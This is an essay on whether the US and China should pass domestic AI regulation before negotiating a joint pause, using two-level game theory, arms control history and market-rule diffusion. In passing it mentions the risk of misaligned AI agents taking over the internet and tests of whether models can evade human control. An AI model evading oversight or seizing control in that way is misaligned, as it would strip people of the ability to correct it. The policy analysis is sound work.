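The United States and China are negotiating over AI while both are still working out how to regulate it at home. The order matters to anyone who wants a joint pause. If national laws make an agreement more likely, supporters of a pause should push for them first. But if passing them early gives up bargaining power, supporters may do better to hold them back until both countries act.

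### One leader, two negotiations

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables at once. Foreign counterparts sit at one table, and legislators, agencies, interest groups and political advisers sit at the other. Any deal reached abroad also needs approval at home, which can mean a formal vote or just the cooperation of the people who must carry it out. Putnam calls the range of deals that would win approval at home a country's "win-set", and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

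Suppose the United States and China want to cap the total computing power their companies use for training, and are negotiating over how to divide it. China's leaders would accept an American share of up to 65%, and the US Senate would accept any share of at least 55%, so the negotiators can settle anywhere between the two. If the Senate insists on at least 62%, a deal is less likely, but any deal they reach will be better for the United States. If the Senate insists on at least 70%, no deal is possible.

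Negotiators use the first effect deliberately. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The second effect can be disastrous. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

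Leaders of dictatorships and monarchies also need domestic support for an international agreement. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, when the military had a special role in approving a naval treaty. Xi does not need a vote, but he would need his security services, economic planners and army to carry out an AI pause.

Putnam also distinguishes cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader makes a promise in good faith but cannot win the domestic support needed to keep it. The United States would have this problem with an AI pause, because no law clearly lets a president stop a training run. Suppose China would lose 2 units of value by slowing its own progress and gain 3 from an American pause. If the United States is certain to pause, China gains 1 unit from the deal. If Chinese officials see only a 60% chance that Congress, the courts and the companies will cooperate, the American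 promise is worth 1.8 units, and China can expect to lose 0.2 units by signing. The chance must be at least two in three for China to break even. Passing a law that gave the president clear authority before the talks began could raise that chance.

An international agreement can also come first and make a domestic policy possible. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised additional stimulus worth 1% of its national output, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and Jimmy Carter, whose energy programme Congress had blocked, promised to end price controls on American oil. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but were too few to win alone. American negotiators occasionally invited their counterparts to press the United States harder. Putnam concludes that the policies needed both foreign pressure and domestic support, though he accepts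 that it is hard to know what governments would have done without the summit.

Some members of Congress and some Chinese scientists would probably welcome similar pressure over AI. But the countries at Bonn were allies, and Germany's chancellor privately favoured the policy he pretended to resist. Trump himself has spoken against a slowdown, so domestic opposition is not the main thing holding him back.

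### The case for starting at home

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, the first of which is to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies. This step does not depend on anyone else's agreement. He says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order, but he considers these evaluators the key to verifying any later promise about pacing. People who have checked training at American companies would know which records matter and how a company could falsify them. A treaty would need people with that experience on both sides.

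The early results also show an obstacle a treaty would face. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If a company hesitates to show its methods to evaluators it chose itself, it will hesitate much more to show them to Chinese inspectors. Discovering this at home is less risky, because a failed domestic arrangement does not cause a diplomatic crisis.

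Domestic rules can also show good faith, provided that they require companies to give something up. A rival learns little from a law that requires only what companies already do, and even less from a company's own promise. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. Chinese officials could see those circumstances as a reason to doubt that the call was sincere. They would have more reason to take a law seriously if it also bound companies that had opposed it.

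*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined such a law in November. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and wider measures to pace the frontier. The first three would provide people and records that an international agreement could use. China might want the speed limits, which raises the question of whether to adopt them without getting something in return.

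A working national system can also give other countries something to copy. For example, China's compulsory registration and testing of AI models has not dramatically slowed innovation, according to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). This is useful evidence against the claim that any regulation would make a country lose the AI race, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a pause, which is meant to slow companies down.

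### Who would carry out an agreement?

According to Asia Society, neither government yet has an institution that could carry out a serious AI agreement, because of an "expertise-authority gap" between the people who can test models and the agencies that can give orders. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

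The nearest Chinese counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that experts formed in early 2025. The association does not test models, but several of its members do. American officials have not engaged seriously with these experts. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it awkward to include in official talks.

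The US and Chinese governments do have some expertise on weapons. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested in secret whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. China's AI safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among the risks. Asia Society suggests that weapons misuse may be the easiest subject to start with, since neither country wants others to learn how to build such weapons.

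These gaps are a reason to build institutions early, but talks need not wait until those institutions are complete. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push both governments to decide who is in charge. It expects the work to take at least a year or two. The result would probably be technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

### Building a lead first

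Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, recommends a different kind of domestic action: closing gaps in US chip controls, stopping Chinese companies from copying American models through fake accounts, and promoting American AI abroad. Anthropic thinks these policies might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that safety talks with China are most likely to be productive when that lead is large, and that governments in a close race may avoid regulation for fear of falling behind.

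The point about regulation is plausible, because a country with a longer lead can slow down for longer before its rival catches up. The history of arms control supports the point about talks much less. The Soviet Union rejected both the Baruch Plan and the missile freeze proposed in 1964 while it was behind. By the time it signed SALT I in 1972, it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States.

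A large American lead might also frighten China into acting. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work before their advantage became permanent.

Timing is also a problem. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei believes that chip controls and better security could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk, but accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If China would need about 12 months to catch up, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the United States could slow down by about a year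 on its own, but a second year would require a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown.

The language that wins support for this policy at home can make a later agreement harder. The policy adviser Falcucci argues in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. The study did not cover political leaders, but in Putnam's terms, such language could narrow the range of acceptable deals in both countries.

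### What a country gives away by going first

PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both centre their plans on a treaty that binds China, and the earlier example shows why a government might also prefer to wait for one. In that example, China gains 3 units from an American pause and loses 2 from its own. If the United States offers to pause only when China does, China can gain 1 unit by accepting. If the United States pauses regardless, China gets the 3 units anyway and has no reason to pause.

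Domestic politics can also be a reason not to start with domestic rules. As the climate negotiations showed, some legislators will accept a costly limit only if foreign competitors accept it too. Campaigners for a unilateral pause are asking these legislators for the version they like least. If Congress rejects it by a wide margin, Chinese officials could conclude that no American president could deliver a joint pause.

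It matters, then, whether people who oppose a pause object to any pause or only to a unilateral one. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi points out that this reason applies only if China keeps building AI, and asks Amodei whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would also count against a joint pause.

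The bargaining argument applies only to restraint that the rival values and that the country would prefer not to exercise alone. If audits protect Americans with little burden, China would not believe a US threat to go without them, and would not make concessions to secure them. Waiting also leaves people exposed to the danger until there is a treaty, which may never come.

Congress could avoid much of the conflict by separating the power to limit AI from the use of that power. A law could pay for inspectors, require companies to report their training runs, and authorise the president to stop the largest runs once China accepted comparable limits. The American limits would lapse if China broke its own. The nuclear testing law of 1992 also depended on what other countries did. A law like this would make an American promise to pause more credible without committing the United States to pause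 before China accepted limits. But if Congress demanded more proof of compliance than China could ever accept, the law would narrow the American win-set until it contained no deal China would agree to.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country regulates AI to protect its own security, whatever the other does, and the two share what they learn.

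The exchanges would cover topics such as how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Some of this knowledge could also help a country build more capable models. Sheehan would share it when it improves safety much more than capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Where technical details are too sensitive, officials could discuss their general approach to testing. The United States could also learn from how China registers models and writes technical standards, without copying its controls on speech.

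Each side would also learn more about the other from regular talks. Sheehan does not expect Americans to believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously. But detailed questions would help show whether an official has worked on the risk, because one who has not will struggle to answer them. Good answers could correct a false belief that the other side is ignoring safety altogether, which is valuable if both governments are willing to slow down but each expects the other to race ahead.

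None of this requires a treaty, but it works only for measures that a country gains from adopting on its own. In the example, China loses 2 units by pausing. If the exchanges convinced Chinese officials that stopping their own companies would protect China by 2.5 units, they would pause whatever the United States did. If they put the protection at 1 unit, they would not pause, even though a joint pause would leave China 2 units better off (1 + 3 − 2). Parallel action therefore leaves out measures that benefit a country only when others adopt them too, and a long pause is probably one of them. Sheehan says his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

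He also insists that the two countries should not use the talks to trade safety measures for chips. Safety research takes sustained effort, he argues, and a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. This argument is convincing for research and testing but less so for a cap on training, because inspectors could check whether a data centre had stopped training without knowing why. If the two countries rule out trades, they may miss the deals for which they most need each other.

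### Do a large market's rules spread?

One country's rules can also spread without talks. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the "Brussels effect". In her 2020 book of that name, she argues that companies often apply strict European rules worldwide when the European market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions of a product costs too much. For example, when the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple switched to that port on new iPhones worldwide.

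AI products meet these conditions only partly. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so if European law requires a company to document and test a model, users elsewhere benefit too. But a company can easily add a filter for European users, or release a model there later or not at all. Meta said in 2024 that it would not offer its new multimodal models in the EU because the rules there were unpredictable.

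Governments also copy each other's laws. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations appeared in Biden's executive order, then in California legislation and the FRONTIER Act. Sheehan says Chinese policy experts readily adapt American ideas too. Shared definitions and testing methods would save negotiators time, although governments can copy a threshold without adopting the same requirements for models that exceed it.

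Rules on development spread much less easily, because market access gives a government power only over sales. A company can leave a market if a limit on training would cost it more than it earns there. The threat of losing market access doesn't affect another government's secret military project, which has no foreign customers. Even a government with a large market can't easily keep out models that people download for free. Kumari reports that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads last year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

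A large market could try to go further, as the Montreal Protocol did by banning trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. The EU, for instance, could refuse to admit any product from a company that trained models above a set size anywhere in the world. It would have to give up some of the best AI services and would probably face American retaliation. It would also need to know what companies were training in American and Chinese data centres, which would be difficult without those governments' help.
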